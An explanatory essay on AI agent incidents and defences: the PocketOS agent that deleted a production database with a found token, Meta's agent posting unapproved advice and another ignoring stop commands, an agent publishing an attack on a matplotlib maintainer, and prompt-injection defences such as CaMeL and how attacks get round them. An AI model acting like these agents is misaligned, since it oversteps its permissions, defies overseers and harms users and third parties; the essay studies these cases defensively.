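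To do that, the agent needed a token, and it found one that PocketOS had created for adding and removing the web addresses of its services. It used the token in a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway instructions. Railway's system deleted the production database, the live one that customers relied on, along with the backups stored in the same volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.

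Railway confirmed the central facts on 28 April. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that the API ran the deletion at once. He also writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, though Railway may know this only from Crane. The credential mismatch, the token's original purpose and the agent's later explanation rest on Crane's account.

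### What PocketOS got back

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

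Reports differ on whether PocketOS recovered all its data. Techzine reports that the company could not fully recover data from recent months. Abdelwahab says Railway recovered the database and that the customer "is back up with all their data". Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Techzine's account matches Crane's first post, so it probably describes the situation before the recovery. Full recovery is better supported, though it depends on statements from the two companies.

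Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved. Those 30 minutes can't have started with Crane's first message, because he says he alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and the firms had lost a Saturday's normal business by the time the data came back.

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer asked on the company's forum for any surviving copy of a volume deleted through the API on 13 April (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). A Railway employee gave a much worse answer than PocketOS later received, saying that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failure, but its customers evidently couldn't count on them to recover data after a mistaken deletion.

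### The same mistake with other limits in place

Suppose the agent still makes the bad decision to delete a volume with whatever token it can find, but PocketOS or Railway has set one thing up differently.

If the token had allowed only changes to web addresses, Railway's server would have refused the deletion. The agent could still have disconnected a customer's website, but PocketOS could have reconnected it. The token authenticated the deletion request properly, but its scope was too wide. A legal commentary on Mondaq is therefore wrong to call the command "unauthenticated".

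It isn't clear that PocketOS could have created such a narrow token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it allowed everything. Abdelwahab disagrees, and lists tokens that cover an account, a workspace, or a project, down to a single environment within it. These scopes limit where a token works, but he describes no limit on what it can do there. A token for the production environment could presumably manage its web addresses and delete its volumes. The only option he describes as having granular permissions is a login system for outside apps. He concedes that Railway's token screen didn't make the right choice obvious, and says the company will revisit it.

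PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the token the agent used also worked in production. If the token had worked only in staging, the agent could have deleted only test data, which a developer might have restored in an afternoon. To protect production data, PocketOS would also have had to keep production tokens off any machine where the agent could read files.

Railway now sells a way to do this. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced in September that all customers could create "sandboxes", isolated machines where a coding agent can work and which the customer can destroy afterwards. An agent on a fresh machine can't find a token that a developer left on her laptop. However, customers can connect a sandbox to their private network so the agent can work with existing databases, which restores some of the access that isolation removed.

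Delayed deletion would have let the agent's command through but made it reversible. Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their systems, already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the API didn't. Railway has since extended the same window to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026) and also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so with a delay he could have undone it that afternoon. In the formula for expected harm, delayed deletion lowers h but leaves t unchanged, because the mistake still takes effect.

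The two-day window helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, which might not happen with an archive that a firm opens only at the end of the month. It also covers only the deletion of a volume, so an agent with the database's password could still empty the tables without deleting the volume. Customers who want data gone immediately also have to wait.

Backups at another company would have reduced the loss, though not prevented the deletion, provided the same credential couldn't delete them. With a nightly copy, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings and could have started restoring the rest without waiting for Railway. The backups in PocketOS's volume gave no protection against this error because, according to Railway's documentation as quoted by Crane, "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

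A copy with a different provider also protects against the provider's own mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a large Australian fund. Copies in other Google regions didn't stop the deletion, but the fund still had a backup at another company. According to a note added to the article, Google Cloud took Railway offline in May 2026 by blocking its account.

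Crane also wants destructive commands to require an approval step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, points out that Cursor asks a person to approve actions by outside tools unless the user exempts the tool. It says that people turn such protections off and that PocketOS's team did so. Crane's post doesn't mention this. Approving every harmless command is tiresome, which gives developers a reason to exempt the tool. They would probably keep an approval step on for longer if it applied only to deletions.

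### Written rules and a written confession

Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own settings both included rules against this sort of action. One rule, as Crane quotes it, forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at Railway isn't a git command, so the agent could have deleted the database while following the rule literally. Another rule, with a swear word for emphasis, forbade guessing, but that only helps if the model recognises that it is guessing.

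Better wording might have helped, but a rule in a prompt only makes some actions less likely. Nothing outside the model checks whether the next command follows the rule. Railway's server received a valid token and a command within the token's scope, but it never received PocketOS's rules. Crane also called such instructions "advisory, not enforcing".

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". News coverage called this a confession. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes Darren Guccione, a co-founder of Keeper Security, who found the explanation "revealing" because the agent said it had guessed and bypassed explicit rules.

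The reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. When a user asks a language model to explain an earlier action, the model writes a plausible answer from the text in its context. Here, that text included the rules, the command and the question of why the model had run it. A model could write the same apology whatever process had produced the command. The reply also cited the git rule as though it covered volumes.

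The agent's log from before the deletion would be better evidence, because it would show whether the agent had noted any assumption about staging. Developers could also repeat the task many times in a safe copy of the system, changing one detail at a time, such as the wording of a rule or the presence of the token. Even without the confession, the command and the token's scope are enough to support Guccione's main conclusion that this was a failure of access control.

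### How often agents choose a stronger tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* measured how common such choices are in 544 simulated scenarios. In each, an agent received a task and six tools, three with limited privileges and three with broader ones. Any of the six could complete the task. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that also opens emails and files. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that the limited-privilege tools were sufficient.

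The researchers made the weaker tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and gave the agent up to five turns. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool while there was still a weaker one that it hadn't tried. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The infrastructure scenarios, which involve running servers and cloud systems, are the closest to PocketOS's case:

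| Model | All scenarios | Infrastructure scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 7.1% |

(The overall figures for the last three models come from adding up the study's results by type of risk.)

The errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in five scenarios, but switched to one after trying one weaker tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. The measure is strict, since an agent that has seen two tools fail has some reason to doubt the third, and a person in a hurry might switch too. Still, the stronger tool exposes more data or allows more damage than the task requires.

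PocketOS's agent also responded to an obstacle by using greater privileges. The comparison is limited, because the agents in the study chose from tools that the researchers had offered them, while PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had meant it to have. The study also didn't test Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet, a related model, had the lowest rate, but even a rate of 2.6% would mean 26 unnecessary uses of a stronger tool in every thousand such situations, and a single command deleted PocketOS's database.

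In the prompt, the researchers told the agent to prefer the weakest sufficient tool and to avoid elevated permissions unless necessary. They also told it to retry at the same level before moving up, but the instructions were still less effective once the weaker tools had failed.

Ordinary safety training didn't reliably help. After training with one method, two small models refused harmful requests far more often, but over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Looking up a calendar entry is a harmless request, so training a model to refuse harmful ones doesn't teach it to handle this one differently.

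Training aimed at privileges worked better. The researchers first trained models on examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them in simulated tasks for finishing with weaker tools. After this training, Qwen3-8B still used an unnecessarily strong tool in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%. Its scores on general tests barely changed, but a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, lost about three points on a test of tool use.

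### Withholding the tool

A developer can instead hide the stronger tool until the task requires it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested a program that decides at each step which tools an agent can see. They described what each of 100 email, calendar and file tools requires, what it produces and how risky it is. Risky tools also require confirmation from a trusted source. For example, the tool that sends email stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

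The rule for what the agent sees is:

visible tools = { i ∈ F : risk(i) = low, or A(i) ⊆ S }

F is the set of tools that could take the next step on the planned route to the goal. A(i) is the set of confirmations that tool i needs, and S is the set of facts established so far. If a user asks only for a summary of an email, the planned route doesn't include sending, so the agent is never shown the sending tool. If no trusted step can supply a missing confirmation, the program stops and asks for help.

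The program chooses the route with the lowest cost:

cost = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The developer sets λ, which determines how long a detour the program accepts to avoid risk.

Iyer and Babu ran 182 tasks with a scripted agent that always obeyed a prompt injection if it could see the tool that the injection named. They ran the attacks on 80 of the tasks, in three wordings each:

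| Tools the agent can see | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Those useful for the next step | 25% | 100% |
| Useful and confirmed, λ = 2 | 0% | 100% |
| Useful and confirmed, λ = 0.5 | 0% | 89% |

The bottom row shows the effect of setting λ too low. With λ at 0.5, the penalty for using a high-risk tool equals that of only two extra steps, so the program planned some routes through a dangerous shortcut. It then withheld the tool that the shortcut needed because nobody had confirmed its use. The agent got stuck on about 20 of the 182 tasks, including half of those that required a confirmation. With λ at 2, the penalty equals that of eight extra steps, so the program took the longer route and the agent finished every task.

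Seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, showed the same pattern. Attacks led to a high-risk call in 25% of trials when the program checked only usefulness, and in none when it also required confirmation. All seven models completed every task that needed a confirmation. With the extra steps, they processed about 17% more text per task.

The zero follows from the design because, unlike instructions or training, withholding a tool doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The perfect completion rate is weaker evidence about real work, because Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks and the tool descriptions to fit together. In a working company, someone has to describe every tool correctly, and a missing or mistaken description could block a legitimate job or expose a dangerous tool.

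The method also doesn't prevent errors with a tool the agent has permission to use. If Crane had approved deleting a staging volume and the agent had then supplied the production volume's number, the program would have allowed the command. Iyer and Babu list wrong inputs to an authorised tool among the failures their method doesn't address.

The method also assumes that the agent has no other way to act. Abdelwahab makes a similar assumption about Railway's own connection for AI tools, saying that its fixed set of operations means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". But PocketOS's agent had a command line and a token, and it called Railway's API directly. Removing deletion from a set of Railway tools would have made no difference while that token was still in the file.

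## CaMeL: separating the model that reads from the power to act

PocketOS's agent could both read files and run commands, so it could use a token it happened to find. An attacker can exploit the same combination through prompt injection.

OWASP's example assistant only had to summarise email, so its developer could remove its ability to send email. An assistant that also answers email needs that ability, but its model receives the user's request and a stranger's message as one stream of text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey instructions in one part of that stream and treat the rest purely as data.

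CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in March 2025, lets a system both read and act but gives these abilities to different parts. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

### A planning model and a reading model

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted text, which goes to a reading model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reading model's answer under a label, and the planning model can have the answer displayed or sent by referring to the label, without seeing the answer itself. An injection in an email can corrupt a stored answer, but it can't make the planning model call another tool.

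Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design. If the user wants a document sent to an address in some meeting notes, the reading model has to extract the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planning model can't detect the substitution. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which uses machine-checked proofs, shows a related failure of the same design, in which the reading model copies private notes into a reply and the plan then sends that reply.

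CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") adds an interpreter, an ordinary program with no AI in it. The planning model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, describes two kinds of tag. Sources record where a value came from, and readers record who may see it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but Saltzer and Schroeder used that word for something else, unforgeable tickets.

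A value computed from other values inherits their history. CaMeLoT simplifies this to a ranking of sources from most to least trusted:

trusted < user < untrusted < reading model

source(result) = the highest-ranked source among its inputs

If even one input came from a stranger's email, the result stays untrusted however many steps follow. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call. One policy denies a password change unless the new password came from a trusted source.

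### Sending Bob a document

In the CaMeL paper's example, the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. She adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. With CaMeL, the request might run like this:

1. The planning model sees only the request. It writes a program that finds the notes, asks the reading model for the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
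2. The interpreter fetches the notes and tags them as untrusted, because other people may have written in them.
3. The reading model reads the notes and returns an address. The plan specifies the format, so the interpreter accepts only something shaped like an email address.
4. The reading model returns the document's name. The interpreter fetches that document and tags it with the people who may read it.
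5. Before the email goes out, the policy checks the recipient and the document. If the user's rules already trust the address and its owner may read the document, the interpreter sends it. If the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter can ask the user.

The reading model can go wrong in steps 3 and 4 because somebody hid instructions in the notes or because it misread the notes. The policy works the same way in both cases.

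| What the reading model returns | What happens |
|---|---|
| An address the user's rules don't trust | The policy blocks the email or asks the user |
| The name of a confidential file that Bob may not read | The policy blocks the email |
| An instruction to delete the notes | The format check rejects it, and the plan contains no deletion |
| The address of another trusted Bob, who may also read the file | The wrong Bob gets the document |
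| The name of last year's version, which Bob may read | Bob gets the wrong document |

In the formula for expected harm, CaMeL brings t close to zero for the first three errors and leaves it at 1 for the last two.

An attacker has fewer ways to affect the result when the plan uses less of the untrusted text. If the user only wants to remind Bob of tomorrow's meeting, the planning model can write the subject and body itself, so only the address has to come from the notes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) analyzes a similar email in a formal model of CaMeL and finds that injected text can't change the subject or body.

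The split also limits what each company sees. The provider of the planning model receives the request but not the notes. Willison points out that the reading model's job is easier, so a smaller model on the user's own device might be able to do it.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can take only the actions in a plan, and that only trusted information, such as the user's request and tool descriptions, determines the plan. The second is that the system enforces its policy on every tool call. Neither part depends on the reading model recognising an attack.

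Untrusted text can still affect which of the actions already in the plan are carried out. If the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue and file it otherwise, a false due date can trigger the payment, unless the policy blocks it. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*.

The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, object in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that attackers can trick people into entering a harmful request, and they propose screening requests first. Screening would catch some attacks but would make errors of its own. Tallam and Miller also object that CaMeL doesn't inspect the final output. A summary can repeat an instruction hidden in a document, and an employee might follow it.

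Information can leak without any forbidden action. For example, if a secret number determines how many times an agent visits a web page, whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the visits. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that even with CaMeL-style tags in place, an attacker who sees the full details of refused requests can learn about private notes. Showing only the name of the refused tool is safe.

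Someone also has to write the security policies. Tallam and Miller expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage such policies, since he struggles with them himself after two decades in the field. Loose rules let harmful actions through, while strict ones tire users with approval requests, as the CaMeL paper warns.

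A CaMeL policy checks one tool call at a time, so it can't naturally express some sensible rules, such as requiring an agent that opens a security ticket to eventually resolve it. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty plans for a security team's agent, and CaMeLoT caught all seven while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They had chosen rules whose violations CaMeL was likely to miss, so the result is weak evidence of how often such faults occur. In a further test, a user in a hurry asked the agent to skip the approval step and cut a computer off from the network. CaMeL's separation of trusted and untrusted text didn't help, because the request came from the trusted user.

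### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a set of simulated jobs in email, Slack, banking and travel. Researchers combine its 97 ordinary tasks with its 35 attacker goals to test whether an agent completes its task and whether it also carries out the attacker's goal.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL's released code in 629 attacked tasks. But this version completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while the study's own competing system completed 59. Other runs had higher completion rates. Tallam and Miller cite an early rate of 67%, and CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks (51%) when Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5. The runs used different set-ups, so the spread mainly shows how much the result depends on the model, the adaptation and the policies.

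Nikolaou and colleagues' run also shows why CaMeL didn't complete the other tasks. In 22 tasks, the plan was allowed but didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planning model might fix. In 17 more, both CaMeL and CaMeLoT blocked the plan for breaking a security rule. CaMeLoT completed the remaining nine, which CaMeL mostly stopped because of details such as who could read a file. The run contained no attacks, so CaMeL's policies blocked at least one harmless task in six. In daily use, some of these blocks would presumably become requests for the user's approval.

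The best evidence comparing the same models with and without CaMeL is from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, where a lead agent delegates work to four specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 112 of its tasks on five models. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers first had to add a description of what every tool returns, because CaMeL's planning model has to write code for output it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output before deciding how to handle it.

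CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which proposes a filter that needs less computation, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. On the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an agent with no defence. Tallam and Miller estimate that a request in which the reading model goes through ten emails could take more than ten seconds.

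Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how easily the model falls for attacks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with no protection in place, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs against GPT-4.1 but in none of 949 against GPT-5.5. They caution that GPT-5.5 may resist only the attacks in this benchmark, because in larger tests, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tried.

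### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by its own CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the lead agent to send a summary of some applications on Slack. The lead agent and the database agent kept to their plans, but the lead agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request, including the summary, as coming from its user, and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

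This is a concrete case of the combined permissions that Parisel warned about. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents can fail in this way if one of their tools returns untrusted data. This was rare in their tests, where attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs on average, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. Their remedy passes instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instructions. With this change, no attack succeeded, but task success on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average.

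CaMeL also needs tools whose meaning is clear, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. A developer can write a policy for sending a certain file to a certain address, but not for clicking a certain point on the screen, because the click might open a menu or delete a folder. Foerster and colleagues nevertheless adapted CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen. The planning model has no access to the screen, so it has to write a branch in advance for everything that might appear. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models working normally. Foerster and colleagues used no policies, and deceptive images could still make the reading model give a false output that sent the agent down a harmful branch.

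Other designs give up less usefulness. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that labels each agent, tool and database, tracks how information moves between them, and blocks forbidden routes or asks the user. They report that none of the benchmark attacks succeeded and that the agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. However, they assume that agents go beyond what a task needs only when an attacker prompts them to, and PocketOS's agent did so without an attacker.

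### Removing the request once it has done its work

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including the kind that CaMeL uses. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

CaMeL trusts the user's request, but the context-minimisation pattern is for cases where the request itself may be hostile. In one example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to make it offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search for current offers. The system then removes the customer's message, including the text about the discount, before the model writes its reply from the search results.

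The pattern also removes everything else the customer wrote. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, consults a database or a doctor, and then explains the diagnosis without seeing the patient's message again. If the patient mentioned that she was pregnant and the summary left it out, the explanation won't take it into account. A stricter version removes the summary as well, so the chatbot can't respond to anything she said when it explains the diagnosis. The same loss of context made moderation models misjudge replies, but here the designers accept it for security.

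They accept it because they think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular applications and preventing them from doing arbitrary tasks. In their safest design for a coding assistant, for example, one model reads outside documentation and converts it into a strictly formatted list of functions, perhaps with names of at most 30 characters. The coding model works from this list and never reads the documentation itself, so it lacks the explanations and examples that a programmer would usually want.

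The format can be even stricter. To collect a month's invoices, an agent could have a separate model read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could then do little more than cause the model to mislabel it as an invoice. The model could also make this mistake with a harmless file.

### A wrong value that the rules permit

The CaMeL paper states that prompt injection is "not fully solved". CaMeL's guarantees cover which actions an agent takes and where data can go, but not whether the reading model's answer is true.

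Say that Nadia asks her assistant to summarise an email from her landlord. The rent goes up on 1 May, but the reading model writes 1 June. The interpreter would give either date the same tags, because both would come from the landlord's email by way of the reading model, and Nadia may read both. A policy that looks only at the tool and the tags must therefore treat them alike:

policy(display, "1 May", tags) = policy(display, "1 June", tags)

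It can block both or allow both, and if it blocks both, Nadia gets no summaries at all.

A policy can also check the value itself and, for example, block any payment above €500. That limits the size of a mistake, but a payment of €400 that should have been €40 still goes through. The policy could reject "1 June" only if it had the correct date, and software that already had the date from another source wouldn't need a model to find it in the email. A second model could read the email too, and comparing the two answers might catch many errors, but that check would rely on another fallible judgement rather than a rule about privileges.

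An attacker can use the same opening. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe an agent that plans to find a company report on the web, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. If an attacker controls the website, the agent can follow its plan exactly and still deliver the attacker's text. They recommend human approval for important emails. The approver can quickly check the recipient but has to read the report to check the summary, and even that may not be enough if the attacker has altered the report as well.

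## Two agents that could publish: Meta's internal forum and the matplotlib dispute

A policy like CaMeL's can stop an agent from emailing a stranger, but an agent can also do harm by posting where it normally posts. In March 2026 an agent at Meta posted wrong technical advice on a staff forum. An employee followed the advice and exposed sensitive data to colleagues who weren't authorized to see it.

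### The answer on Meta's forum

The Information, a technology news site, first reported the story, using internal messages and an incident report. An employee had asked a technical question on the forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer under the question without the engineer's approval. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) adds that only the engineer should have seen the reply.

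The employee who had asked the question took the advice, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. For almost two hours, Meta staff could open company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta rated the incident "SEV1", its second-highest severity level.

Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". The statement doesn't mention company data or deny that staff could have looked. Engadget cites a source who said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access, but suggests Meta may simply have been lucky.

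Clayton also said that the agent had done nothing except give a bad answer, which a person could have done too. Clayton has a point, since people often post bad advice on work forums, and the agent changed no settings itself. By contrast, The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* recounts that another agent had deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, and ignored her commands to stop. The Verge counters Clayton by saying that a person might have tested the advice before sharing it. Neither The Verge nor Engadget describes the advice, so it is hard to tell whether an expert would have spotted the mistake.

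### An unneeded privilege and an unchecked answer

The engineer had asked for an analysis, which required the agent to read the question but not to post anything. Clayton described the agent as running "within a secure development environment", which evidently still let it write to the forum. The agent was apparently supposed to ask before posting, but the forum accepted the post without approval. As at PocketOS, nothing outside the model enforced the rule. A read-only token for the forum would have enforced it.

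The other failure was the employee's decision to act on the answer without enough checking. Clayton said the employee knew a bot had written it, citing the disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. Clayton added that the incident wouldn't have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks".

Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, says in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach" and only needed a person to trust it. The agent didn't need access to the systems that held the data, but it did need permission to post, and the employee needed enough privileges to expose the data. If the employee's change had required a second engineer's approval, it might never have been made. According to Engadget, Meta's internal report also listed other causes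 of the breach, which the article doesn't specify, so the advice alone may not have been enough to cause it.

### If the agent had returned a private draft

If the agent had been unable to post, it would have shown its answer only to the engineer. He might have noticed the mistake, tested the advice, or decided not to reply. He might also have pasted the answer into the forum unchanged. The Verge says it isn't clear whether he planned to post it. He may have asked the agent because he didn't know the answer himself, and if so, he would probably have struggled to find the error.

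A draft that he posted under his own name could even have been more persuasive than the agent's post. Suppose that agents write 100 wrong answers, and compare three invented outcomes:

| What happens to the 100 wrong answers | Answers posted | Share that colleagues follow | Answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents post them with an AI label | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Engineers discard half and post the rest, and colleagues trust them no more than the agents | 50 | 40% | 20 |
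| Engineers discard half and post the rest, and colleagues trust them twice as much | 50 | 80% | 40 |

In the last row, the engineers catch half of the errors, but the company is no better off. If engineers say that a model wrote the answer and that they haven't tested it, colleagues have less reason to give it the extra trust. The draft also gives the engineer time to try the advice on a test system before posting it.

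### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

A month before the Meta incident, an agent had published a piece attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib. Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and people download it about 130 million times a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes what happened after he turned down the agent's code.

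The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software for agents that work with little supervision. It had submitted a change that it said made one operation 36% faster. Matplotlib requires that every new contribution involve a person who understands the change, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh closed the submission, explaining that the task was for human contributors.

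On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, naming Shambaugh in the title. It had looked through his earlier work and found that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him. It used this to accuse him of hypocrisy, claiming that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". It then linked to the post from the closed submission. In *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a second post about the dispute, the agent listed "made it a permanent public record" among its achievements.

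In its attack, the agent correctly said that Shambaugh had closed the submission without reviewing the code, because an agent had sent it. But it invented his motives, and he says it presented other made-up details as fact. It also left out that the task was meant for a newcomer to learn from. Shambaugh had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than he would have needed to make it himself. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

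The agent apologised in the thread and in another post, but the attack stayed online.

### How independently the agent acted

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" and denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the criticism began, the operator told the agent to "act more professional".

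One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". It stands between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not", and Shambaugh reads it that way. He considers three explanations of the attack:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published it without being told to | 75% | It worked day and night for 59 hours, and produced research and long posts faster than a person could |
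| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward and could message the agent throughout |
| A person wrote it while posing as an AI | 5% | Nobody had reported such an attack before, and people do pose as bots elsewhere |

These odds are his own judgement. The 59 hours of steady activity are good evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could have ordered the attack in one short message. Willison (2026), in a note with the same title as Shambaugh's post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but that it would also be trivial for somebody to prompt one to do it. The agent's private logs might have shown whether the operator ordered the attack, but the operator deleted the machines it ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is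 This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to "stand down" when it was right. The file also included the rule "Don't be an asshole", which didn't prevent the attack. Shambaugh can't tell how much of the file the operator wrote and how much the agent added. He thinks it most likely that both wrote parts of it and that the operator monitored the result only loosely.

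If the operator's account is true, the agent had a website mainly for the operator's convenience. The operator had told it to blog often about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages from it. A private log would have served the same purpose without giving the agent a public audience. The operator ran the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but didn't protect Shambaugh.

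Taking away the agent's website would have had a limited effect. An agent that contributes code also has to answer reviewers in public, so it could have put the whole attack in a comment on the closed submission. An operator who wanted the attack could also have published it personally. A private draft would have helped most if the agent acted alone and the operator was willing to read what it wrote, but someone who habitually tells an agent not to ask might have approved the draft unread.

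### Readers, control and authorship

At Meta, only the company's own staff could read the agent's post, but it still caused harm through one reader who had the power to change something important. Anyone could read Rathbun's post, and the harm to Shambaugh depended on how many strangers believed it. They needed no special privileges to repeat the accusation.

Meta also controlled the forum and the systems that held the data, so it could remove the answer and cut off access to the data. Shambaugh didn't control Rathbun's website. Maintainers can hide comments on their own project, but only the agent, its operator or the company hosting the site could take down the post. For days Shambaugh didn't know who the operator was, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

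The answer at Meta was labeled as AI-written, and Rathbun wrote openly as an AI agent with a grievance about how people treated AI agents. Readers could tell that an AI had written each text, but they still had to work out whether it was true. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked straight to its post. His estimate doesn't come from a survey, and people who comment may differ from those who only read, but it suggests that an accusation can persuade people even when it is openly written by an AI.

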